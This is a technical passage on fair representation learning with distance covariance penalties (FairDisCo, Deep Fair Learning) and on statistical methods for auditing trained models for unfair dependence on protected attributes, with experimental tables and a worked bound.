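The first two methods to apply distance covariance or distance correlation to representations used variational autoencoders. An autoencoder learns features by training one network, the encoder, to compress each input and another, the decoder, to reconstruct it. In a variational autoencoder, the encoder produces a normal distribution for each person, and the model samples that person's features from it. A penalty keeps these distributions close to a standard normal one. *The Variational Fair Autoencoder* (Louizos, Swersky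 and colleagues, 2015) adapted this design to fairness by giving the decoder the protected attribute separately, so that the features did not need to encode it, and by penalising differences between the groups' feature distributions.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Fair Representation Learning*, replaced that penalty in their method FairDisCo with

Σ_a ∫ (p(r, a) − p(r) p(a))² dr,

where p(r, a) is the joint density of features and attribute, and p(r) and p(a) are the separate ones. They call this distance covariance, but it is not the quantity that Székely and colleagues defined. It gives every frequency of the features the same weight, whereas dCov² gives low frequencies more. Both are zero only under independence, but they react to scale in opposite ways. Doubling all eight features in FairDisCo's experiments would divide its penalty by 2⁸ = 256, whereas it would double dCov². The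 pull towards a standard normal distribution limits such stretching.

FairDisCo requires a categorical protected attribute and a normal distribution for each person's features, which together give the integral an exact formula. The normality assumption, which Huang and Liu criticise because real data may not be normal, applies to noise that the encoder adds. The developer chooses this noise, and the features of a whole group can still follow a mixture of many normal distributions. A more practical limitation is that the encoder takes the protected attribute as an input, so anyone using the model must know it.

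On the Adult income data, FairDisCo had a parity gap of 0.6 percentage points, compared with 1.1 for the best competing method. It also had a 14.9 per cent higher AUC (the probability of ranking a random high earner above a random low earner). On health insurance records, with patients over 75 as the protected group, all methods had parity gaps below 0.2 points. The outcome, a hospital stay in the following year, was only weakly related to the age group.

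Yamada, Konishi and Kawahara (2026), in *Predictive Fair Representation Learning with Variational Autoencoders*, retested FairDisCo by training new random forests on its features, one to predict the outcome and another to predict the person's sex. They also tested an extension that moves the features of people with the same outcome closer together. The equalised-odds gap in the table is the sum of the differences between groups in true and false positive rates, in percentage points.

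| Features for Adult | Accuracy (%) | Sex guessed correctly (%) | Equalised-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary variational autoencoder | 81.3 | 93.1 | 9.9 |
| FairDisCo | 79.8 | 64.6 | 32.9 |
| FairDisCo with outcome labels | 83.5 | 64.0 | 6.6 |

The forests trained on the two fair representations predicted sex no better than always guessing "male", which is correct for about 67 per cent of the people in Adult. FairDisCo, whose penalty is designed for demographic parity rather than equalised odds, nevertheless had over three times the equalised-odds gap of the ordinary autoencoder. The extension did not help on a German credit data set with only 1,000 people, where the ordinary autoencoder was more accurate than either fair method and had a smaller equalised-odds gap.

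The other method comes from *Learning Fair Representations via Distance Correlation Minimization* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2024; first appeared in 2022). According to Huang and Liu, it combines a variational autoencoder with graph Laplacian regularisation, which penalises weighted squared distances between the features of pairs of people. The sample dCov² is also a weighted sum over pairs, with weights from the centred attribute distances. Unlike FairDisCo, the method accepts continuous attributes. Huang and Liu call it Dist-Fair, and in their experiments on photographs it lost far more accuracy than penalties on the predictions did.

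Both methods train the features mainly to reconstruct the input, which includes much that is irrelevant to the prediction.

### Deep Fair Learning

Shi and colleagues drop the decoder and train the encoder and head together for a particular task. Their method, Deep Fair Learning, dates from 2025, with a revision in 2026. Its objective for demographic parity is

prediction loss + λ dCov²(A, R) − μ dCov²(Y, R),

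where Y is the true class, coded with one column per class. The last term rewards features that depend on the class. For equalised odds, the conditional distance covariance S, computed between A and R within each class, replaces dCov²(A, R). All the main experiments use this second version, with a single setting α between 0 and 1:

α [prediction loss − dCov²(Y, R)] + (1 − α) S.

Because of the reward, the objective can fall without limit as the features grow. Multiplying all features by c multiplies both S and dCov²(Y, R) by c, and the head can divide by c to keep the prediction loss the same. Scaling the features up therefore lowers the objective if α dCov²(Y, R) is larger than (1 − α) S. If it is smaller, shrinking the features towards zero lowers the objective. Shi and colleagues prevent the unlimited growth by clipping every feature to between −10 and 10.

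With the fourth-power class weights described earlier, an occupation with 1 per cent of the people gets one ten-thousandth of the weight of an occupation with 10 per cent. It will also often have fewer than the four people per batch that the estimator needs. Shi and colleagues increased the batch size from 128 to 256 for their data with 28 occupations, but this still averages only about nine people per occupation.

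### A bound on the group gap of later heads

Shi and colleagues also prove how much unfairness a new head can create when the features are only approximately independent of the attribute. For two groups with shares p and q = 1 − p, every head h with norm at most M satisfies

|E[h(R) | A = 1] − E[h(R) | A = 0]| ≤ M/(2pq) × √dCov²(A, R).

The left-hand side is the gap between the groups' average scores. The norm measures how sharply the head's output changes with the features. For a single feature r, the norm is the square root of ∫ h′(r)² dr, where h′ is the slope of h.

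The proof for a single feature is short. Let F₁(r) and F₀(r) be the shares of each group whose feature is at most r.

1. The two-group identity gives dCov² = 2p²q² × energy distance.
2. In one dimension, the energy distance equals 2 ∫ (F₁ − F₀)² dr. Therefore √(∫ (F₁ − F₀)² dr) = √dCov² / (2pq).
3. Integration by parts turns the gap between the average scores into the absolute value of ∫ h′ (F₁ − F₀) dr.
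4. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most √(∫ h′² dr) × √(∫ (F₁ − F₀)² dr). The first factor is at most M, and the second is the quantity from step 2.

With several features, the energy distance equals twice the squared distance between the groups' average similarity functions, computed with the distance kernel introduced earlier. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives the same bound for functions built from that kernel.

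In the opening example, √dCov² is 0.0158 and 2pq is 0.5, so the gap is at most 0.0316 × M. The head h(r) = r, used between 0 and 1, has a norm of 1, so its gap is at most 0.032, while the true gap is 0.001. A head that rises linearly from 0 to 1 as r goes from 0 to 0.001 has a slope of 1,000 and a norm of √(1,000² × 0.001) = 31.6, so the bound and the true gap are both 1.

The bound says little about several common kinds of head:

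- **Hard thresholds.** A yes-or-no decision jumps from 0 to 1, so its norm is infinite. Shi and colleagues handle this by approximating the decision with a smoother head of norm at most M and adding twice the approximation error. A closer approximation usually needs a larger M, which loosens the rest of the bound.
- **Flexible networks.** With more features, the norm penalises abrupt changes more heavily. Networks with the common ReLU activation are made of flat pieces that meet at kinks, and with two or more features a single kink already makes the norm infinite. Such a network also needs an approximation.
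- **Rare classes.** The equalised-odds version divides S by the weight of the class before taking the square root. If 10 per cent of borrowers default and the groups are equally balanced within each outcome, the bound for defaulters is 81 times looser than the bound for those who repay.

Feng, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Fair Representations via an Adversarial Framework*, gave a different guarantee, for later models whose output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the features. This also excludes hard thresholds. Gupta, Ferber and colleagues (2021), in *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation*, proved that limiting the mutual information between features and attribute limits the parity gap of any later decision rule. In the opening example, the mutual information is 1 bit, the maximum for two equal groups, so it indicates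 the danger even though dCov² is tiny. But mutual information is much harder to estimate for long feature vectors.

Shi and colleagues also bound how far a trained model can fall short of the best possible value of their objective. For n people and d inputs, the bound shrinks roughly as n^(−β/(2β + d)), where β describes how smooth the ideal encoder and head are. For Adult, which has 101 inputs, halving the bound would take over 10¹⁵ times as much data if β = 2. The theorem also applies to the exact minimum of the training objective, which gradient descent may not reach. It therefore gives no practical assurance about the networks in the experiments.

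### Experiments and retraining

Shi and colleagues tested the method on five data sets:

- Adult, with income as the outcome and sex as the attribute;
- Bank, where the model predicts whether a Portuguese bank's client will take out a term deposit, and the attribute is being under 25 or not;
- BIOS, short biographies from which the model predicts one of 28 occupations, with gender as the attribute;
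- MOJI, tweets labelled happy or sad, with African-American or Standard American English as the attribute;
- CelebA, photographs of celebrities, with four outcomes and three attributes.

For text and photographs, existing networks supplied the inputs and stayed fixed, while Deep Fair Learning trained a smaller encoder on top of them.

They measured a class gap and a score gap. The class gap is the root mean square, across the true classes, of the difference between the two groups' rates of correct predictions. With two classes, it is zero if and only if the predictions satisfy equalised odds. The score gap, which relates to demographic parity, is the largest difference, across all thresholds, between the shares of the two groups that score below the threshold.

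To test retraining, they froze the encoder and replaced its head with a new one trained without a fairness penalty. Each cell gives accuracy, class gap and score gap, in that order. The CelebA row is for predicting wavy hair, with gender as the protected attribute.

| Data | No penalty | Deep Fair Learning | New head on the same features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 77.7 / 3.6 / 12.5 | 79.2 / 3.4 / 7.3 | 79.3 / 3.5 / 7.5 |
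| Bank | 90.7 / 2.4 / 11.3 | 90.6 / 2.3 / 8.2 | 90.1 / 2.7 / 8.7 |
| BIOS | 79.8 / 15.6 / 6.7 | 77.9 / 9.0 / 6.2 | 77.8 / 9.5 / 6.8 |
| MOJI | 71.2 / 39.0 / 39.9 | 74.6 / 10.5 / 8.4 | 74.2 / 10.9 / 9.1 |
| CelebA | 83.5 / 29.1 / 48.1 | 80.1 / 3.5 / 18.0 | 79.5 / 5.5 / 19.5 |

Large improvements mostly remained with a new head. It kept 98 per cent of the reduction in the class gap on MOJI and 92 per cent on BIOS and CelebA. Small improvements were less likely to remain. With the new head, the class gap on Bank and the score gap on BIOS were slightly larger than without any penalty. Gaps were also larger in some of the other CelebA tasks. For example, when the outcome was "attractive" and the attribute was black hair, the class gap was 5.8 without a penalty, 5.8 with Deep Fair Learning and 7.0 with a new head.

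The gain in accuracy on Adult does not show that the penalty improves predictions, because the unpenalised model there was a logistic regression rather than a neural network. Yamada and colleagues' random forest reached 83.1 per cent accuracy on the original Adult inputs. A real gain is plausible on MOJI, because 80 per cent of the African-American English tweets in the training data were happy and 80 per cent of the others were sad. A model that relies on dialect will make more mistakes wherever the link between dialect and sentiment is weaker.

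### Comparison with rival methods

Deep Fair Learning ranked first or second among the fairness methods in 30 of 48 comparisons, which covered accuracy and the two gaps in 16 settings. Thirty-six of these comparisons come from CelebA, where the tables show only five methods, and the other twelve include ten methods. If all methods were equally good, each would rank first or second about 17 times on average, so 30 is a good result but less dominant than it sounds.

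The strongest rivals were CFair-EO and LAFTR-EO-CE, which apply adversarial training to the features within each class. CFair-EO beat Deep Fair Learning on all three measures on BIOS, with an accuracy of 78.4 per cent, a class gap of 8.9 and a score gap of 6.1, though by less than the variation between runs. When predicting whether someone in CelebA looks young, with gender as the attribute, LAFTR-EO-CE was 2.6 points more accurate than Deep Fair Learning at nearly the same fairness:

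| Method | Accuracy (%) | Class gap | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Fair Learning | 79.5 | 2.4 | 11.1 |
| LAFTR-EO-CE | 82.1 | 2.2 | 11.9 |
| CFair-EO | 82.1 | 2.7 | 17.7 |

Deep Fair Learning had the smallest score gap in all four CelebA tasks with gender as the attribute. It also equalised error rates best for "attractive", with a class gap of 2.9 compared with 7.8 for CFair-EO. For "smiling", however, DiffMCDP, a penalty on the predictions, reduced the class gap to 3.5, compared with 5.4 for Deep Fair Learning.

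The results on Bank are less informative. Seven of the nine competing methods had accuracies between 59 and 73 per cent, compared with 90.7 per cent for logistic regression. Shi and colleagues looked for versions of each method with at least 95 per cent of the unpenalised accuracy, and took the most accurate version if none qualified. The low accuracies suggest that these seven methods were poorly suited to the data or poorly tuned.

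### Does it help to penalise features instead of predictions?

On BIOS, Shi and colleagues compared applying a conditional penalty to the features with applying the same penalty to the head's outputs. In separate runs, they varied α for the feature penalty, where a lower α gives fairness more weight.

| Penalty on BIOS | Accuracy (%) | Class gap | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.8 | 15.6 | 6.7 |
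| Features, α = 0.9 | 78.8 | 12.0 | 6.8 |
| Features, α = 0.7 | 77.8 | 9.4 | 6.4 |
| Features, α = 0.5 | 71.7 | 8.5 | 6.0 |
| Features, α = 0.3 | 62.3 | 8.8 | 6.3 |
| Features, α = 0.1 | 48.5 | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Outputs, α = 0.7 | 64.8 | 5.1 | 7.8 |

At α = 0.7, the feature penalty gave much higher accuracy than the output penalty. But features and outputs have different scales and numbers of components, so the same α does not make the two penalties equally strong. It is fairer to compare the output penalty with the feature penalty at α = 0.3, which gave similar accuracy. In that comparison, the output penalty had a much smaller class gap but a larger score gap. Shi and colleagues tested the output penalty at only one α, so it is unclear which penalty gives the better trade-off for the original head, and the case for penalising features depends on retraining.

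The reward for dependence on the class made little difference. Removing the reward at α = 0.7 changed the accuracy from 78.1 to 77.9 per cent, the class gap from 9.1 to 9.0 and the score gap from 6.2 to 6.5, all within the variation between runs.

Protecting several attributes at once was harder. With gender, black hair and pale skin joined into one vector, the gender class gap for wavy hair fell from 29.1 to 12.1, but it fell to 3.5 when gender was the only protected attribute. Accuracy was also higher with the combined vector, at 82.7 per cent compared with 80.1 per cent for gender alone, so the combined penalty was probably weaker for gender. Shi and colleagues measured the gaps for each attribute separately, not for combinations such as pale-skinned women.

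### New tasks

The retraining experiments kept the original outcome. Retraining on a different outcome is riskier for features trained with the conditional penalty, because they are independent of the attribute only among people with the same original outcome. In BIOS, features that perfectly encode occupation and nothing else meet this condition, but they still reveal a lot about gender wherever men and women hold different jobs. A new head that predicts salary could use that information. For features intended for many tasks, the unconditional penalty is safer for demographic parity, because features that are exactly independent of the attribute remain so whichever outcome a new head predicts.

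Yamada and colleagues tested such a change of task on the Adult dataset. They trained the extended FairDisCo, whose fairness penalty is unconditional, with income as the outcome, then trained a new random forest on its features to predict an age label. This forest was 82.4 per cent accurate, with an equalised-odds gap of 6.0 points between men and women. A forest trained on the original inputs was 81.9 per cent accurate, with a gap of 17.4 points.

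## Testing a trained model for unfair dependence

A penalty lowers dependence during training, but some usually remains in the finished model. An auditor can measure it by running the model on new data and comparing the predictions with the protected attributes. The auditor doesn't need access to the model's internals.

### The procedure

1. Before looking at any results, choose the fairness criterion, the attributes and the largest disparity that would be acceptable.
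2. Collect data that played no part in training the model or choosing λ.
3. Run the model and record its predictions, together with any yes-or-no decisions that follow from them.
4. Join the attributes into one vector, in comparable units, and compute the bias-corrected distance correlation between this vector and the predictions.
5. Run a permutation test with 999 shuffles, keeping each person's attributes together. For equalised odds with a yes-or-no outcome, compute the statistic within each outcome and shuffle only among people who share that outcome.
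6. Report the distance correlation and the gaps between subgroups beside the p-value, with the number of people in each subgroup.

### Why mutual independence is the wrong hypothesis

Lee and colleagues also describe a test of mutual independence, which uses JdCov and shuffles each attribute separately. If the attributes are related to each other, the hypothesis of mutual independence is false whatever the model predicts. In the COMPAS data, age differs between ethnic groups (p ≈ 6 × 10⁻⁴⁶), so with enough data the test would reject independence even for a model that gave every defendant a random score. Lee and colleagues note that a significant result could reflect either the related attributes or an unfair model, and say they have no reliable way to distinguish the two.

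If each shuffle keeps every person's attributes together, the test separates dependence between the predictions and the attributes from dependence among the attributes, even with JdCov as the statistic. The part of JdCov that involves only the attributes is the same after every shuffle, so only the part that contains the predictions can affect the p-value.

### Large samples

At the 5 per cent level, the chi-square test of Shen and colleagues rejects independence when the bias-corrected distance correlation, which estimates dCor², exceeds 2.84/n. The table shows how quickly this threshold falls as the sample size n grows. The last column gives the smallest observed gap between two groups' positive rates at which the test rejects, about 1.96/√n, for a yes-or-no decision that is positive half the time and groups of equal size.

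| People in the audit | Threshold for the corrected value | Gap in positive rates |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.028 | 19.6 points |
| 1,200 | 0.0024 | 5.7 points |
| 20,000 | 0.00014 | 1.4 points |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000003 | 0.2 points |

(The formula printed by Lee and colleagues leaves out the subtraction of 1 from the chi-square variable, which raises the threshold to 3.84/n. For two yes-or-no variables, the false-positive rate would then be about 2.8 per cent instead of 5.)

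Lee and colleagues tested their penalised recidivism models for independence on about 1,200 people, and all the p-values were close to zero. They had expected this, because they chose λ to reduce disparities while keeping the model accurate, not to remove all dependence. The penalties still reduced CCdCov on the test set by more than 90 per cent, from 0.0113 in the unpenalised model to 0.0010 with the CCdCov penalty and 0.0008 with the JdCov penalty. The p-values alone would not show this improvement. However, differences between subgroup averages still made up 9 to 10 per cent of the variance in the predictions, so the rejections of independence were not just a result of the sample size.

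Sample size matters more for the motor insurance model, whose test set has about 20,000 policies. According to the agi-lab tutorial, a permutation test on the model's predictions is likely to be significant simply because the sample is so large.

This is also why Lee and colleagues do not use p-values to choose λ, for example by picking the smallest λ at which the test no longer rejects independence. With a large validation set, even a trivial dependence would lead to a rejection, so this rule could result in a very strong penalty that reduces accuracy for little gain in fairness. With a small validation set, a model trained with no penalty could pass, so a developer could make a model pass by validating it on fewer people.

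### Small samples and small subgroups

Failing to reject independence in a small sample does not show that a model is fair. Suppose a model flags half of all people, and the true flag rates of two equally large groups differ by 15 percentage points. With a sample of 100 people, the test would miss this gap about two times in three.

Power is lowest for small subgroups, where fairness gerrymandering can do the most harm without being detected. The COMPAS test set averages about 50 people in each of its 24 combinations of sex, ethnicity and age band. If half of all people are flagged, a test comparing one subgroup of 50 with the other 1,150 people would detect a true 10-point gap only about 28 per cent of the time. With two groups of 600, it would detect the same gap 93 per cent of the time.

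Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, calculated how large a subgroup must be for any result to count as significant evidence that the model disadvantages it. If the model rejects half of all people, at least 9 members of a subgroup of 10 must be rejected for the result to be significant. If the model rejects 90 per cent of all people, even a subgroup whose members are all rejected must have at least 35 members, because the probability of 35 people all being rejected by chance is 0.9³⁵, or 2.5 per cent. For any smaller subgroup at that rate, an auditor should report that there are too few data to tell whether the model disadvantages it.

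Their method computes a confidence interval for the gap from a normal approximation, or a Bayesian interval if any of the four counts (positive and negative decisions, inside and outside the subgroup) is below 30. These intervals are more useful than the method's final result, which is a violation whenever the gap differs significantly from zero. In a very large group, even a tiny gap would count as a violation.

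Testing many subgroups creates false alarms as well. If 24 independent tests each have a 5 per cent false-positive rate, a perfectly fair model has a 71 per cent chance of triggering at least one false alarm. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure requires stronger evidence when there are more tests, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the subgroups that the auditor flags.

### Testing against a tolerated disparity

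An auditor usually wants to know whether a disparity is large enough to matter, and a confidence interval shows this more directly than a test of exact independence. Suppose the auditor tolerates a gap of up to 5 percentage points between the flag rates of two equally large groups, and the model flags about half of all people.

| People | Observed gap | p-value for no gap | 95% interval for the gap | Conclusion |
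|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 2 points | 0.005 | 0.6 to 3.4 | Within the tolerance |
| 100 | 15 points | 0.13 | −5 to 35 | Undecided |

Judged by p-values alone, the audit of 20,000 people would fail the model and the audit of 100 would pass it.

*Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) presents a formal test of whether a group's disparity exceeds a tolerance. The disparity is the group's average on some measure, such as its rate of positive predictions, minus a target, such as the overall rate. The null hypothesis is that the disparity lies between zero and the tolerance. The auditor certifies a violation only if a one-sided lower confidence bound exceeds the tolerance. With a tolerance of 5 points and an observed disparity of 8, a standard error of 1 point gives a lower bound of 6.4, so the auditor certifies a violation. A standard error of 3 points gives a lower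 bound of 3.1, which is evidence of some disparity but not of one above the tolerance.

In large samples, the test wrongly certifies a violation 5 per cent of the time when the disparity exactly equals the tolerance, and almost never when it is smaller. This guarantee requires a target that is known in advance or estimated much more precisely than the group's average. An overall rate computed from the audit data generally does not meet this condition, so it is safer to compare two groups directly and include the uncertainty in both. Certifying compliance requires more than failing to certify a violation, because the upper confidence bound must lie below the tolerance.

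Tang and colleagues also propose two more sensitive tests for early screening, where missing a violation is worse than raising a false alarm. Part of each test statistic compares two random halves of the same group, which gives no information about the disparity. With the settings in their simulations, the large-sample formula implies that the more powerful test raises alarms as often as a procedure that does so at random 5 per cent of the time and otherwise runs a one-sided test at the 8 per cent level. When the disparity equals the tolerance, the alarm rate is 12.6 per cent. An ordinary one-sided test at the 12.6 per cent level seems the better choice for screening, because it would detect violations more often and raise fewer false alarms when the disparity is well below the tolerance.

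The tolerance has to come from law, policy or the consequences of the decision. For example, the four-fifths rule of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission says that a group's selection rate should be at least 80 per cent of the highest group's rate. *Statistical inference for individual fairness* (2021) converts this into a tolerance of 1/0.8 = 1.25 for a ratio of prediction losses. Ferrara and colleagues express the rule as a limit of 20 percentage points on the difference in rates, which can give a different answer. Selection rates of 5 and 3.5 per cent violate the ratio rule but satisfy the 20-point limit, because they differ by only 1.5 points.

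Setting a tolerance for distance correlation is harder because its size is difficult to interpret. Confidence intervals are also less straightforward near independence. The bootstrap, a common method for computing them, draws new samples with replacement from the observed people. The observed sample then serves as the population, and its dCov² is V, so the bias-corrected estimates from the new samples average V instead of U. This restores the upward bias that the correction had removed. For yes-or-no decisions, a confidence interval for the gap in rates avoids both problems.

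According to *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026), most existing fairness tests assume a fixed data set and a null hypothesis of exactly zero disparity. The paper instead develops tolerance-based audits for data that arrive over time. Repeating an ordinary test as data accumulate produces too many false positives. For two yes-or-no variables, testing at the 5 per cent level after each of five equal batches gives a false-positive rate of about 14 per cent.

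### Allowing for legitimate differences

An auditor may accept that predictions differ between groups if legitimate features, such as qualifications, explain the difference. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) presents CONDOR, a method for auditing systems that rank people. It uses kernels to remove what the legitimate features can predict from both the ranking and the protected attributes. It then computes the distance correlation between the two remainders and tests it by permutation.

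Ferrara tried CONDOR on rankings built from the COMPAS and Adult data, adding a known amount of influence from the protected attributes. The test rejected more strongly as this influence grew. When random noise replaced the protected attribute, CONDOR correctly found no dependence, while partial distance correlation and a kernel-based conditional independence test both rejected. Noise is an easy case because it is also unrelated to the legitimate features. CONDOR also gave high p-values in simulations where the attribute was related to those features but had no influence of its own on the ranking.

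The theory behind the method is less secure. The proof that its score is zero under conditional independence equates distance covariance with the size of the ordinary covariance between the remaining parts, but the two differ when ordinary distances are used. If the legitimate features affect how much both remaining parts vary, distance covariance can be positive even under conditional independence, as in Shah and Peters's earlier example of prediction errors.

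In an audit of five real data sets, CONDOR and an unconditional test together classified race in the Adult data set as a direct influence on the ranking, and most other attributes as having no influence. A finding of "direct influence" could also arise because the auditor left out a legitimate feature. "No influence" means only that neither test rejected its null hypothesis, possibly because of low power.

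### Judging a model by its own penalty

If a model was trained to minimise distance covariance, a low value of the same statistic on the training data does not prove that the model is fair. The permutation test assumes that, under independence, the real pairing of predictions and attributes is no different from a shuffled one. Training breaks this assumption, because gradient descent adjusts the predictions to make the statistic small for the real pairing. A very flexible network could reach a value near zero on its training data while its predictions for new people still depended on sex.

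Validation data have a milder version of the same problem. If a developer tries 17 values of λ and keeps the one that looks best, part of the chosen model's apparent fairness is luck. Lee and colleagues avoided this by evaluating once on the test set, and the results showed little sign that the models had overfitted to the penalty. CCdCov for the two penalised recidivism models was 0.0009 on the training data, compared with 0.0010 and 0.0008 on the test data.

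Distance covariance can miss the same kinds of dependence on new data as on the training data. Training may have lowered it only by moving the remaining dependence into patterns to which it gives little weight, or by bringing the scores closer together. Lee and colleagues warn that subgroup distributions can remain dispersed even when the penalty is small. Their validation results show that the penalty's value can be a poor guide to subgroup differences. When λ rose from 20 to 80, CCdCov fell only from 0.0005 to 0.0004, but the share of prediction variance between subgroup averages fell from 16.6 to 8.8 per cent.

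An auditor should therefore add measures that the training did not target, such as subgroup gaps in the final decisions or the accuracy of a classifier that predicts the protected attribute from the model's outputs. Ferrara's thesis describes another classifier, which predicts the attribute from how much each feature contributed to each output. This classifier can detect a model that favours a group on one feature and penalises it on another, so that the effects cancel in the outputs. If the developer retrains the model until it passes these checks too, the next audit needs new data.
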